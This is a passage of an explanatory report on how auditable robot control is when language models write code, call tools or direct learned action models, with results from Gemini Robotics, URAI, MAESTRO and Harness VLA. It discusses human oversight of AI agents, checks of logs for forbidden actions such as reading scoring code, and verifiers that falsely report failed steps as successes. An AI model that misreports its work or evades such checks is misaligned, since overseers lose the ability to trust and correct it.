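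The models in these tests are older than Astra and Opus 5.5, so the success rates are probably out of date, but the effect of the cursor still matters for safety testing. A model that seems harmless with direct control may be much more capable after someone adds a cursor. Berman and colleagues argue that an evaluation should treat a model's access to tools as part of the system, because a small change in tools can greatly change what the model can do.

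### Reviewed tools in an unreviewed order

Suppose a user tells URAI to put the mug on the plate and keep the gripper away from the laptop. Before the task, a reviewer could read the code of the pick-and-place tool, run its tests and freeze that version. The reviewer would find that, on the real arms, URAI checks planned motions for collisions with the robot and the table but apparently not with objects on the table, so a path could go through the laptop. The reviewer could then require a keep-out zone inside the tool.

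The reviewer could not read the order of the calls, because the model has not chosen it yet. With 13 tools, there are 28,561 possible sequences of four calls, even before counting the different pixels and other arguments. Some of these sequences would be harmful even if every tool worked perfectly. For example, the model might decide that the laptop is in the way and use the pushing tool to move it, which would bring the gripper up to the laptop.

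A person could instead approve each call. In URAI's tests, the models averaged between 3.5 and 10 motion calls per attempt, and a dry run could show the plan for each motion before the arm moved. Approving these calls is far more practical than approving π0's motions every half second, but the person would have to judge each call without knowing the next one. They might approve putting the mug down near the edge of the desk, not knowing that the arm would then swing back for the plate and could knock the mug off.

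Ge and colleagues logged every command, recorded which version of the tools each attempt used, and checked the logs for forbidden actions such as reading the scoring code. They found none. After the task, an investigator who has the image, pixel, arguments and reply for each call can often tell whether the model chose badly or the tool was faulty. In the failed folding attempts, the pinch was in the wrong place because the model had picked the wrong pixel, but the log does not show why it picked that pixel.

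Replay is only partly possible. Running a tool again with the same inputs should produce the same plan, but asking the model again may produce a different call. The company that hosts the model may also have changed or withdrawn it. An open-weight model avoids being changed or withdrawn in this way because anyone can download and keep it. Jia and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, packed four objects into a box in 5 of 5 trials, as Astra did, but took almost 10 minutes instead of 7.

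Anyone approving the tools should also specify which model will use them, because success can depend on the model. When Jia and colleagues gave different models the same robot functions for assembling two pairs of parts, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 5 of 5 trials, GPT-5.6 Terra in 1 of 5, and GPT-5.6 Luna in none.

Agent as Policy gives a reviewer less to approve in advance, because only its basic commands and the software behind them stay the same. URAI can have the same problem. In the block-and-bowl task, the first trial produced a new script that the next two reused. Such code can still help an investigator afterwards. In the pin task, the log links the gripper's coordinates to the program that calculated them, and the program's text shows that it assumed a length for the pin. But Astra wrote that program when the pin was already in the gripper, so nobody could have questioned the assumption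 before the task began.

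## Designs that place a planner or a program above a learned action model

Several groups have placed a general model above a VLA, aiming to combine the general model's ability to replan with the VLA's speed and skill at handling objects. The general model selects the next step and checks whether the last one worked, and the VLA moves the arm.

Developers connect the layers in two ways. In the first, a model called an orchestrator splits a task into steps, sends each step to the VLA as a short instruction in ordinary language, and judges whether it succeeded. The VLA controls all of the robot's movement. In the second, a program or coding agent calls the VLA as one of several functions and can leave part of the motion to conventional software.

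### Instructions in ordinary language

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a system that places an orchestrator, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, above a VLA that is also called Gemini Robotics 1.5. The orchestrator is the successor to the model that failed to fold any dresses when it wrote code without demonstrations.

Suppose a user says, "Pack the suitcase for a trip to London." With the user's permission, the orchestrator looks up the travel itinerary and a weather forecast and decides which clothes to take. It then sends the VLA an instruction such as "pack the rain jacket into the luggage". The VLA divides this into steps of a few seconds each, such as picking up the jacket from the wardrobe, and turns them into motion. It can also write these steps as text. The orchestrator uses camera images to determine when the jacket is packed, then sends the next instruction.

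The orchestrator calls the VLA as a tool and can give it any sentence as an instruction. A function like `plan_path` can report that no path exists, but a VLA will usually produce some motion even when it can't carry out the instruction. The orchestrator therefore has to observe the robot to determine whether the VLA can do the task.

The team tested this system on eight long tasks with two kinds of two-armed robot. One task had nine steps, two required the robot to remember how a scene had looked, and three required a web search. The VLA alone reached progress scores of at most 44%, while the full system often scored near 80%. These are not success rates, and the VLA alone was at a disadvantage on the web search tasks because the orchestrator handles searching. On one kind of robot, the team gave the VLA extra training to make it more reliable on long tasks.

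The choice of orchestrator mattered a great deal. The team also paired the same VLA with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model without the extra training in embodied reasoning, and sorted both systems' failures by cause.

| Cause of failure | Gemini 2.5 Flash as orchestrator | ER 1.5 as orchestrator |
|---|---:|---:|
| Planning: wrong plan or wrong instruction | 25.5% | 9% |
| Success detection: step ended too early or too late | 6% | 4% |
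| Action: the VLA did not complete the step | 13% | 9% |
| Total | 44.5% | 22% |

Better planning accounts for 16.5 of the 22.5 points of improvement. Even with the better orchestrator, planning and success detection caused more failures than the VLA did. These failures are easier to investigate because the log contains the planner's instructions and the success detector's verdicts in readable form.

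The last cause, action failures, is harder to interpret because it fell from 13% to 9% even though both systems used the same VLA. The drop could be chance, but a clearer instruction, or one sent at a better moment, may also have made the VLA's job easier. Some failures labelled "action" may therefore have started in the layer above the VLA.

### The Gemini models of 2026

Google kept this division of work in its later models. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, released in April, can call a VLA, a web search or any function a developer defines (Graesser and Xu, 2026). It can also write code, though in Graesser and Xu's main example the code measures something instead of moving the robot. To read a pressure gauge, the model zooms in on the image, marks points on the dial and runs code to calculate the proportions between them. This raised its success rate at reading instruments from 86% to 93%.

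*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, July 2026) announced a new VLA, a new orchestrator called ER 2, and a smaller VLA that runs on the robot itself. Earlier Gemini VLAs controlled only a humanoid's upper body. The new one can make a humanoid walk to a table, pick up a watering can, carry it to some shelves and put it in a bin on the bottom shelf. The smaller VLA can adapt to a new two-armed robot, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

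ER 2 manages tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, and it can coordinate different kinds of robots. Developers can give it navigation functions as well as VLAs. According to *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026), it watches continuous video and plans the next step while the robot is still moving, which avoids the pauses of earlier systems. Those pauses were also the easiest moments for a person to read the next instruction and stop it, so a developer who wants human approval would have to restore them.

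Google also uses the orchestrator for some safety functions. Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person comes near and lets it resume once the area is clear. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests whether an orchestrator refuses unsafe tool calls, recognises impossible tasks and asks for help when it is unsure. A halt that depends on a model interpreting video will fail whenever the model misses the person.

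Developers can use ER 2 through Google's public services, while the two VLAs are available only to early-access partners. Most outsiders can therefore test how the orchestrator plans, but not how the VLAs respond to its instructions.

### A VLA as one function among others

Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* that a VLA should be a tool inside a program. They come from Hexafuture, the company behind URAI. They object that a VLA gives the rest of the system only a chunk of actions and a stop signal, so nothing outside the network records which steps remain, what must be true before the next one, or what to do after a failure.

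One experiment on LIBERO compared a VLA trained with the instructions to another trained with the instructions blanked out. The first succeeded in 96.2% of trials and the second in 92.3%, so the robot could nearly always work out the task from the scene alone. This is strong evidence that LIBERO is a poor test of following instructions. It is weaker evidence about VLAs in general, because training does little to make a network use words it does not need, and π0.7 did follow many instructions in unfamiliar kitchens.

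In one simulated task, a robot has to put a kebab and some bread in an oven and then close the door. A VLA called XR-1 sometimes closes the door after putting in only the bread. HexaAnything, a system built by Gao and colleagues, adds a program whose rule for closing the door can be read by someone who has never seen the robot. The program calls XR-1 to move the food, keeps a record of what is in the oven, and checks after each call whether both items are there before it allows the door to close.

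*MAESTRO* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2025, since revised for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning) leaves much less to the VLA. A vision-language model writes Python that calls separate tools for outlining objects, measuring depth, choosing a grasp and planning a collision-free path. It runs the code for one step, looks at the result, and either continues or rewrites the code. The VLA, π0.5, is another tool the model can call for short skills such as picking up an object and placing it elsewhere. Shi and colleagues ran their main tests without it.

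*Harness VLA* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) divides the work according to whether the robot is touching something. The planner is a coding agent, but it sends the robot one structured tool call at a time instead of writing programs for it. It chooses from a short list of functions that is fixed during the test. Six are conventional, such as moving the gripper to a point, turning the wrist and letting go. The seventh, `VLA_ACT`, runs a VLA with frozen weights. In kitchens, the planner gets two more functions for driving the robot's base.

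To put a carton in a basket, the planner finds the carton in the camera image and moves the gripper near it. It then calls `VLA_ACT` with an instruction and a stopping condition. Once the VLA has grasped the carton, the planner can use the conventional functions to carry it to the basket and release it. The planner moves the gripper first so that the VLA starts from a position that resembles those in its training data, which should make changes elsewhere in the room matter less.

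| System | What stays in code or tool calls | What passes to the VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 1.5 | Planning, web searches, judging success | All motion |
| MAESTRO | Finding objects, choosing grasps, planning paths, checking results | Short skills, when the model chooses to use the VLA |
| Harness VLA | Choosing the target, moving through free space, turning the wrist, releasing | Grasping, tight placement, buttons, drawers, doors and taps |
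| HexaAnything | Order of steps, conditions, checks, recovery | Handling objects, one local instruction at a time |

Three of these four systems still use code or tool calls to control motion. HexaAnything, for example, can call both a VLA and ordinary robot tools. Gemini Robotics 1.5 leaves motion to the VLA, which receives its instructions as a series of English sentences.

### What the upper layer adds

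Two of the groups ran the same VLA with and without the upper layer, which makes its contribution fairly easy to see. All of these tests were in simulation. RoboCasa365 is a set of household kitchen tasks, and RoboTwin tests two-armed robots in randomly altered scenes. For Harness VLA, the table gives the better of two planners, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. (This Codex is a recent coding agent, not the model that Liang and colleagues used in 2022.)

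| Test | Upper layer | VLA alone | VLA with upper layer |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| LIBERO-PRO | Harness VLA | 50% | 82% |
| RoboCasa365 | Harness VLA | 30% | 57% |
| RoboTwin | Harness VLA | 50% | 58% |
| RoboCasa365 | HexaAnything | 57% | 61% |

The two results on RoboCasa365 used different VLAs. HexaAnything started with a much stronger one and gained far less from its upper layer. Perhaps such a layer mostly corrects mistakes that a better VLA would not make, although the two groups also tested under different conditions.

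Before its tests on LIBERO-PRO and RoboCasa365, the Harness VLA agent practiced on one arrangement of each task, resetting the scene as often as it needed, and saved the sequence of calls that succeeded. Zhang and colleagues repeated one group of LIBERO-PRO tasks without these saved sequences, using Claude Code as the planner.

| Change | VLA alone | Harness VLA without practice | Harness VLA with practice |
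|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Changed task | 45% | 79% | 87% |
| Moved objects | 42% | 31% | 87% |

The planner helped immediately when the task changed, because it could read the new instruction and direct the VLA to the right object, but without practice the system did worse than the VLA alone when the objects moved. The planner seems to need experience to learn where to place the gripper before it hands over control.

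HexaAnything's gains varied widely between tasks. Success rose from 17% to 48% on the oven task and from 22% to 37% on putting bread and a sausage on each plate, with 100 trials in each condition. Giving XR-1 twice as long on the sausage task did not help, so the improvement came from the checks and retries, not from extra time. On short tasks with few decisions, the gain was only about 3 points. Codex, using the same language model and VLA, reached 59.5% overall against HexaAnything's 61.1%, which suggests that a general coding agent can provide much of the benefit.

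Tests of MAESTRO provide some evidence about when a VLA is worth calling. Shi and colleagues compared MAESTRO without its VLA tool to π0.5 on eight tasks with a real arm, running five trials per task. MAESTRO had the highest average progress score on six, including turning a cube so that a chosen side faced up, where it scored 88% and π0.5 scored 30%. π0.5 did best at folding a towel and hanging a mug on a holder. In a separate test of clearing a table, adding π0.5 as a tool made MAESTRO 2.3 times as fast, a clearer gain than the rise in its progress score from 89% to 94%.

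MAESTRO's performance depends on its harness as well as its tools. The harness is the software that combines tools into reliable procedures, gives the model instructions for using them and checks their results. On three tasks, the average progress score was 76.9% with the full harness and every tool except the VLA. Without the harness, it fell to 33.0%, about the same as a much simpler system with only basic tools.

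**A fixed sequence** of calls can preserve much of the benefit of planning during the task. Harness VLA has a mode in which a "task card" lists the calls in order, including the instructions for the VLA. A vision-language model finds the objects in the new scene, and the software runs the card without the planner. This mode succeeded in 72.6% of LIBERO-PRO trials, compared with 78.5% for Codex planning as it went. The 72.6% is probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues used the same trials to choose the best card for each task and to report its success. The fixed programs in the URAI study did much worse than a model that could look again, but a task card has built-in grasp checks and limited retries, and the VLA can respond to new images during each grasp. A person could also read and approve the card before the robot starts.

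### Knowing when a step is finished

An orchestrator or program has to determine when to take control back from the VLA. π0.5 keeps producing motion until something stops it, so when MAESTRO calls it, a second vision-language model checks the scene about twice a second and interrupts when the step is complete or the robot needs a new plan. A mistake in this check can spoil a good grasp or let the program continue with nothing in the gripper.

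Shi and colleagues had people check 372 of MAESTRO's judgments about whether a step had succeeded, and 89.8% were correct. Based on the published rates, about 36 of the errors were false reports of success and only 2 were false reports of failure, so MAESTRO passed roughly one in five failed steps as a success. This also weakens the finding that 47 of 63 failed subtasks later recovered, because Shi and colleagues counted recoveries from the system's own log.

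ER 2 has a similar difficulty, according to Google's figures. When the model sorts video frames into five levels of progress, it is right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. It is better at finding the moment of an event, such as the point at which to stop pouring coffee. Hansen and Xu give an accuracy of 91.3% for this task and an average error of 0.96 seconds. A robot that receives 50 commands a second would carry out 48 of them in that time. Such a delay matters more when pouring coffee than when packing a jacket in a suitcase.

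Gao and colleagues try to make false success less likely by giving HexaAnything's verifier more answers than yes and no. It can also return "blocked", "safety stop" or "insufficient evidence", the last of which makes the robot look again. A completion signal from XR-1 does not count as success. But the verifier still relies largely on images, and Gao and colleagues cite studies in which vision-language models count and locate objects poorly.

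### One failed step, layer by layer

In one of Harness VLA's simulated trials, the robot had to put a box of cream cheese in a basket. The planner called `VLA_ACT` to grasp the box, then called the function that moves the gripper towards the basket. During the move, the planner detected that the gripper was empty, so it went back and called the VLA again. This time the robot grasped the box and completed the task.

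An investigator can separate this failure into two parts from the order of the calls in the log. The VLA missed the box, and the planner then started the next step as if the grasp had worked. The investigator could also check whether the instruction named the right object and whether the gripper started in a sensible place. If both were fine, the fault lies in the VLA's motion, but the log contains no estimate of the box's width or intended finger position that would help explain it.

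In MAESTRO, a robot using conventional motion functions failed on its first attempt to grasp a whiteboard eraser. The model looked at the new image, changed one line of its program to lower the grasp height, and succeeded on the next attempt. It could make this correction because the code set the grasp height. In the cream cheese trial, the planner had no such value to change and could only move the gripper and call the VLA again.

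Some systems also record an explanation when a step fails. EMERGE-Policy (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives each step a target object, an intended change and a test for completion. If the test fails, a language model writes a diagnosis and the system adds a recovery step. The test would help an investigator because it was written before the outcome was known. The diagnosis deserves less trust because it is a guess from the available evidence. If the VLA caused the failure, that guess is based on no more information about why the network acted as it did than the investigator has.

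Now suppose that a robot with an orchestrator is told to put the mug on the plate and keep the gripper away from the laptop, and that it hits the laptop while reaching for the mug. The log might show one of these:

- The orchestrator sent "pick up the mug" and left out the laptop. This is a planning failure, and anyone can find it by reading the instruction.
- The orchestrator sent "pick up the mug without touching the laptop", and the VLA hit the laptop anyway. The log establishes which layer failed but not why.

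In either case, the orchestrator may then report success, because the mug is in the gripper and its completion test did not include the laptop. Someone reading the log could also find this third mistake, but only by comparing the reported success with the original command.

Engineers can better locate a fault by replacing one layer and repeating the task. Google tests ER 2 with a person steering the robot in place of the VLA. If the person succeeds with the same instructions, the VLA is the most likely cause of the failure, although the person may have understood a vague instruction that a network could not follow. Engineers can test the orchestrator by replacing it and keeping the VLA, as in the comparison with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

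A design like Harness VLA's would let engineers protect the laptop during only part of the task. They could build the 15 cm keep-out zone into the function that carries the mug to the plate, but not into `VLA_ACT`, which could move the arm outside the area around the mug even when asked only for a grasp. Calling the VLA again can correct a missed grasp but can't undo damage to the laptop, so the VLA's commands would need a separate check before they reach the motors.

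## What robot companies release and whether competition lowers auditability

Most companies that build general-purpose robot models now use a learned network to produce the motion. Their systems differ more in which component chooses the steps of a task and whether that component outputs anything a person can read. Few of these systems do paid work so far, and most factory robots still run programs that engineers wrote for one job.

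### What current systems let a person read

Google DeepMind uses separate models for text and motion. Its model card for the small VLA that runs on the robot, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists numbers as the only output, while *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) lists only text for the planner. The planner can also run code and call functions, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics ER 2 Preview*, so developers can still use code for task-level decisions when a VLA moves the arm.

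Google DeepMind's product page *Gemini Robotics 2* claims that the larger VLA can explain its approach while it acts. Such explanations would help someone supervising the robot, but they don't prove that the network moved the arm for the stated reason.

Figure, a Californian company that makes humanoid robots, also separates slow planning from fast motion, but its planning network doesn't send instructions in words. *Introducing Helix 02* describes three networks. The first interprets the scene and the command, the second sets targets for every joint 200 times a second, and the third keeps the robot balanced and drives the motors 1,000 times a second. The first network sends the second one lists of numbers called "latents", whose meaning the networks learned during training. Engineers could log these numbers, but someone reading the log could not tell whether the robot was about to fetch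 a bowl or close a drawer.

The Chinese delivery company Meituan published a VLA in November. Le Fil Robotique's *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026), an AI-written summary of the company's paper, describes an agent above the VLA that stores tasks and resumes them when conditions allow. The table compares these systems with π0.7, URAI and Nvidia's GR00T N1.

| System | What moves the robot | What chooses the steps | What a person can read | Help with inspection |
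|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Robotics 2 with ER 2 (Google DeepMind, July 2026) | VLA | Separate planner | Planner's instructions and tool calls | VLA can explain its approach, according to the company |
| Gemini Robotics On-Device 2 (Google DeepMind, July 2026) | VLA | Whatever the developer adds | The instruction | Model card recommends adding a reasoning model and low-level controllers |
| π0.7 (Physical Intelligence, April 2026) | VLA | A person or a second model | Subtasks in words, sometimes pictures of the goal | Developers can log both |
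| Helix 02 (Figure, 2026) | Two networks | A third network | The command | None in the launch announcement |
| GR00T N1 (Nvidia, 2025) | VLA | The VLA or the developer's software | The instruction | Open weights, so outsiders can test it |
| Meituan-Robotics-0 (November 2026) | VLA | Agent with stored tasks | Probably the stored tasks | No measured results for the agent |
| URAI (Hexafuture, 2026) | Conventional tools | Frontier model, one call at a time | Tools' code and every call | Logs of commands and tool versions |

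Other companies build On-Device 2 and GR00T N1 into robots, so the auditability of the finished robot depends partly on what those companies add.

The table may also become outdated quickly. In September, Figure released Helix 2.5, which no longer starts from a vision-language model. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Figure trained it from random weights on Index, the company's dataset of human behaviour. Some roboticists may not want to call Helix 2.5 a VLA. This makes little difference to auditability, because a learned network still produces the motion.

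### Demonstrations, pilots and paid work

Figure's test of Helix 2.5 was a fairly strict demonstration. The robot tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes it had not seen before. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a person stepping in for safety. It succeeded in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for an identical network not trained on Index. The robot had practised the three tasks elsewhere, so only the homes and objects were new. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* notes that the figures come from the company and have not been independently peer reviewed.

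Figure's work at a BMW plant in South Carolina was closer to normal use. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) cites BMW's account of a ten-month pilot in 2025. The Figure 02 humanoid positioned more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour. BMW added safety barriers and partitions. *figure ai*, a profile on the investment research site Sacra, reports 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots at the same plant.

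Some companies describe their deployments as commercial:

- The robotics company Actor runs an autonomous wheel loader that loads dump trucks in Utah, using models from Physical Intelligence. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) calls this "a real commercial deployment".
- Skild AI, a start-up in Pittsburgh, supplies a general-purpose model for robots on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston. The Indian Express' *Skild AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines* reports that the companies call it an early commercial deployment.
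- Robot.com has nearly 40 wheeled humanoids working for about a dozen customers, according to 凤凰网's *联手Physical Intelligence，美国配送机器人创企进军人形机器人* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. In June it was still developing a custom model for them with Physical Intelligence, so this count says little about how many VLAs are at work.

Larger deployments are still at the planning stage. The logistics company GXO intends to use up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials starting in 2027 go well. Salvador also reports that 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot. Owners will be able to schedule a remote expert to supervise unfamiliar or complicated tasks, so a completed chore will not always show what the robot can do alone.

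Salvador cites an industry count of five million industrial robots in operation in 2025, up 9% in a year. Even if GXO buys all 1,000 humanoids, they will equal only 0.02% of that number. The count does not separate robots that use recent AI models from those that don't, but Parada, announcing Google's newest models in July, wrote that most robots are still pre-programmed or remotely controlled for narrow, repetitive work. Skild AI gave a similar description in March. Both companies sell an alternative, so they have a reason to stress the limits of conventional robots, but little reason to exaggerate how common those robots are.

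VLAs have therefore replaced very little in factories so far. The programs they do replace will usually be ones that engineers wrote and tested, because code as policy is rarely used outside the laboratory. None of the deployments above is known to run code written by a language model.

### How competition could reduce auditability

Investors have put more than $5 billion into five robotics companies, although some of it will go into hardware and factories rather than learned control. Construction Physics reports that NEURA Robotics raised $1.4 billion, Figure $1 billion and Apptronik $520 million, while China's Unitree raised about $900 million by going public. Skild AI raised $1.4 billion in a round led by Nvidia and SoftBank.

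Much of this competition is over data. Intel Capital's *Figure Exceeds $1B in Series C Funding at $39B Post-Money Valuation* lists computing power and data collection among the uses of the funding. In *Project Go-Big*, Figure announced a partnership with an owner of more than 100,000 homes to help it build the world's largest dataset for training humanoids. The Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* that Figure has since committed $3.5 billion to computing power for Helix and that its dataset grows by about 35 minutes of human activity every second. At that rate it would gain about 50,000 hours a day, roughly five times the total length of the company recordings that π0 learned from. The title of *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) mentions more than 100,000 hours of robot recordings.

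A company with this much data has a strong reason to choose a design that improves with more of it. Demonstrations improve a VLA much more than they improve a program that a person can read. This could lead companies to choose VLAs even for jobs that a readable program could do.

The way companies fix failures may matter more. Physical Intelligence found that its partners used the same routine for problems as different as an inside-out garment and an ingredient that fell out of a scoop. They collected demonstrations, trained a model, tested it on the robot and used the failures to decide what to record next. After four days of this, one start-up, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of metal spacers. A developer who works this way can fix a failure without learning its cause, and so has less reason to pay for tools that would find the cause. In a conventional program, a developer usually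 has to find the faulty step before repairing it.

Frequent updates also make models harder to audit. In a Skild AI press release (2026), the company's chief executive describes its aim as "building systems that continuously learn and improve, even during deployment". Physical Intelligence runs its models on its own servers for most of the partners it shows and advertises that it can update them rapidly. Customers benefit from the improvements, but a reviewer's approval applies only to the version tested, which may no longer be available when an investigator needs it, as with hosted frontier models.

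Companies also compete on results that leave out safety and auditability, so a company could lead a ranking of success rates with a robot that often breaks safety rules. Figure's headline number is how often its robot made the bed or folded the towel. SafeVLA-Bench, cited by Li and colleagues, checked simulated robots for safety as well as success. Tabletop policies with success rates above 90% were unsafe in 18% to 28% of episodes. In household kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful attempts broke at least one safety rule.

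Buyers could demand more, but the clearest published example does not mention readable decisions. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that the trials must validate "safety, security and technical requirements" and that the companies will judge each use against agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations. A robot could meet all of these even if no one could explain why it dropped a box. The contract may require logs or documents that the announcement does not mention.

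### Why competition may not be the cause

Google's researchers trained RT-2 to output actions directly in 2023, and Understanding AI credits that model with starting the robotics boom. The investment race therefore came after this design, which suggests that commercial rivalry did not initially push out readable code, although it may well have helped the new design spread. When members of the RT-2 team left to found Physical Intelligence, they looked for investors who would treat it as a research company and not press for short-term revenue, though they also expected it to become enormously valuable.

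Performance explains much of the shift from generated code to learned motion, even without competition between companies. Generated code handled cloth badly, so a university laboratory with no competitors would also have switched to learned motion for it. Competition may have made dexterous tasks more prominent, but people would want robots to fold laundry without it.

Generated code also returned to robot control in 2026, when competition was most intense. Frontier models had become good at writing code to control robots, largely because AI companies had been competing to build better coding agents. That competition led to more robot code that people could read, though robots would run much of it before anyone had read it.

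The return of code did not make robots safe either. Li and colleagues describe an evaluation in which a frontier model moved a real gripper directly, and the researchers stopped the tests after unsafe actions damaged the hardware. On a drone benchmark, models that were excellent at writing code often did poorly on physical safety. Switching from code to VLAs therefore gives up less safety than one might expect from how readable programs are, but it still makes failures harder to explain.

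Industrial buyers also have to make sure a robot is safe, which limits how far a supplier can neglect checking. But a buyer can make a robot safe to use without a readable controller. BMW's barriers protected people from a humanoid whatever its network made it do. GXO wants robots that work alongside its staff, where a barrier is less practical, so it may have to ask more about what determines a robot's actions.

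Google's terms prohibit users from relying on its robotics models, including its planner, for safety-critical work. This includes any setting where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage. Read literally, the restriction could exclude a lot of ordinary work near people, since even a slow robot arm can break a laptop. It leaves much of the responsibility for making a robot safe with whoever builds the model into a product.

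### The reasons companies give

Companies' own explanations are the closest thing to direct evidence, and they are mostly about performance. Figure objects to the traditional method of joining separate controllers for walking and handling objects, because the robot has to walk, stop, steady itself and then reach. It calls these handoffs slow, brittle and unnatural. Figure's *Helix* lists speed and generalisation among the advantages of the first Helix's design, in which one network plans slowly and another moves the robot fast. Skild AI objects that experts must do conventional programming task by task, which is hard to scale.

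Helix 02 also includes the clearest example of a network replacing code. Figure states that its balance network replaces 109,504 lines of hand-written C++. Anyone with access to those lines could, in principle, have traced a fall to a particular rule or setting, which is much harder in a network with 10 million parameters. However, the code kept a humanoid stable and was not a program that a language model wrote for a task. It was also Figure's own code, so replacing it probably made little difference to what outsiders could inspect.

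Google's on-device VLA is the closest example of a release that gave up readable steps for speed. Google DeepMind (2025) presented the first version in June 2025 as a way to deal with latency and poor connections. The full Gemini Robotics system included a model that reasoned about which actions were safe. The on-device version was only a VLA, so developers had to build in safety themselves, according to *Google’s new robotics AI can run without the cloud*. Google advised them to connect it to another Gemini model with a safety layer and add a low-level controller for critical checks.

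The card for the second version gives much the same advice. It also says that outputting only actions, not text, is a safety benefit because the model cannot write harmful content. That is true, but it also means a supervisor gets no text from the model about what it is doing.

This trade-off is real, but it is weak evidence that competition lowered auditability. Google still offers the full system, and a robot that loses its connection cannot rely on a planner in a data centre. A company without rivals might therefore have made the same choice for a warehouse with unreliable Wi-Fi.

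Developers can make a smaller trade of this kind with Google's planners. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* says that written thinking makes the decisions of Gemini Robotics 1.5 more transparent. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* says that the planner released alongside that model has an adjustable thinking budget, so developers can reduce its reasoning to get faster responses. If thinking improves transparency as Google says, reducing it may also make the robot less transparent. The number of developers who do this is unknown.

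None of these companies says it made a robot harder to inspect because of competition. There is also no public example here of a customer who asked for readable decisions and was refused, or who turned down a cheaper robot because nobody could audit it. This absence is weak evidence, since companies rarely publish their design debates or the technical terms of their contracts. It is plausible that competition is lowering auditability, but there is no direct evidence for it.

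### Where auditability has fallen and where it was already missing

Helix 2.5's network is hard to audit, which is a problem for anyone investigating an accident in a bedroom. But Helix 2.5 did not lower auditability by replacing a readable program, because no earlier program could make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes.

Factories have more to lose, because a general-purpose network that takes over a conventional robot's job replaces a program that the plant's engineers could read, test and correct line by line. This may happen on lines like Foxconn's, but it is unclear from the announcement whether Skild's model replaced such a program or manual work, which would have involved no robot program.

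Competition does not always reduce auditability. VLAs have become somewhat easier to follow since 2023, even as companies have competed to build them. RT-2 normally output only numbers, whereas π0.7 and Google's current system also use subtasks or instructions in words. Companies added these steps mainly because they helped robots finish longer tasks.

But this also means that whether companies keep the readable steps depends on how much the steps help the robot. Figure has used latents between its planning and motion networks since the first Helix, so it never replaced sentences with latents there. If other companies find that latents work better than words, they will have a commercial reason to switch, and their customers have published few demands that would stop them. A company that tested both and chose latents for a small gain in speed would be much better evidence that competition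 lowers auditability than anything public so far.

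## Technical ways to keep learned robot actions checkable

Developers can make a VLA easier to audit without replacing it with a program. They can train it to produce a readable step before each motion, put a safety filter between it and the motors, or examine the numbers inside the network. Safety filters have the strongest test results so far, but they can enforce only limits on quantities such as distance, speed and force. A readable step can cover almost anything people can put into words or pictures, but the robot might not follow it.

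### Written reasoning before the motion

The VLA in *Gemini Robotics 1.5* takes camera images and an instruction, and it can write a short text, called a thinking trace, before it outputs a motion. In one example, a humanoid packed objects into a bag. Each trace gave the next step, such as picking up a tennis ball with the left hand, and roughly described the motion, such as moving the left arm forward. When a water bottle slipped out of the robot's right hand and landed near its left, the next trace described picking it up with the left hand.

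A supervisor can use these traces to anticipate the next few seconds, but they leave out a lot of detail. For example, "left arm moves forward" could describe a path that avoids the laptop or one that hits it.

Google's team reports that the robot made considerably more progress on tasks with several steps when thinking was on. The team says this is because the network first breaks a complicated instruction into simple ones, which are easier to convert into motion. It also claims that the thinking traces make the robot more interpretable and safer to operate, but its evidence for this is qualitative.

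Reasoning can improve a robot's performance without being a true account of its decisions. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional" if it helps the robot and "faithful" if it reflects how the network chose the action. They had a person compare the reasoning of two versions of Alpamayo, Nvidia's driving VLA, in 200 examples. The later version, which had extra training to improve its driving, often planned better paths even where its reasoning was unchanged or worse. A developer who watches only performance could therefore miss a decline in the reasoning.

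### Changing a robot arm's reasoning

A more direct test is to change only the text and see whether the arm acts differently. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) ran this test on DeepThinkVLA, which writes a few sentences of reasoning before each chunk of ten actions. They used ten simulated tabletop tasks from LIBERO, with 600 attempts in each of four conditions. To corrupt the reasoning, their software replaced each object's name with that of another object, so "turn on the stove" became "turn on the cream cheese box".

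| Instruction | Reasoning text | Success at the original task |
|---|---|---:|
| Correct | Correct | 97.3% |
| Correct | Wrong objects | 76.5% |
| Wrong objects | Written by the model from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Wrong objects | Correct, inserted by the researchers | 59.3% |

The last two rows have the same wrong instruction and differ only in the reasoning. Inserting the correct reasoning raised success by 47.8 percentage points, with gains on all ten tasks. The text therefore affects what this robot does and doesn't only repeat what the network had already worked out from the camera image.

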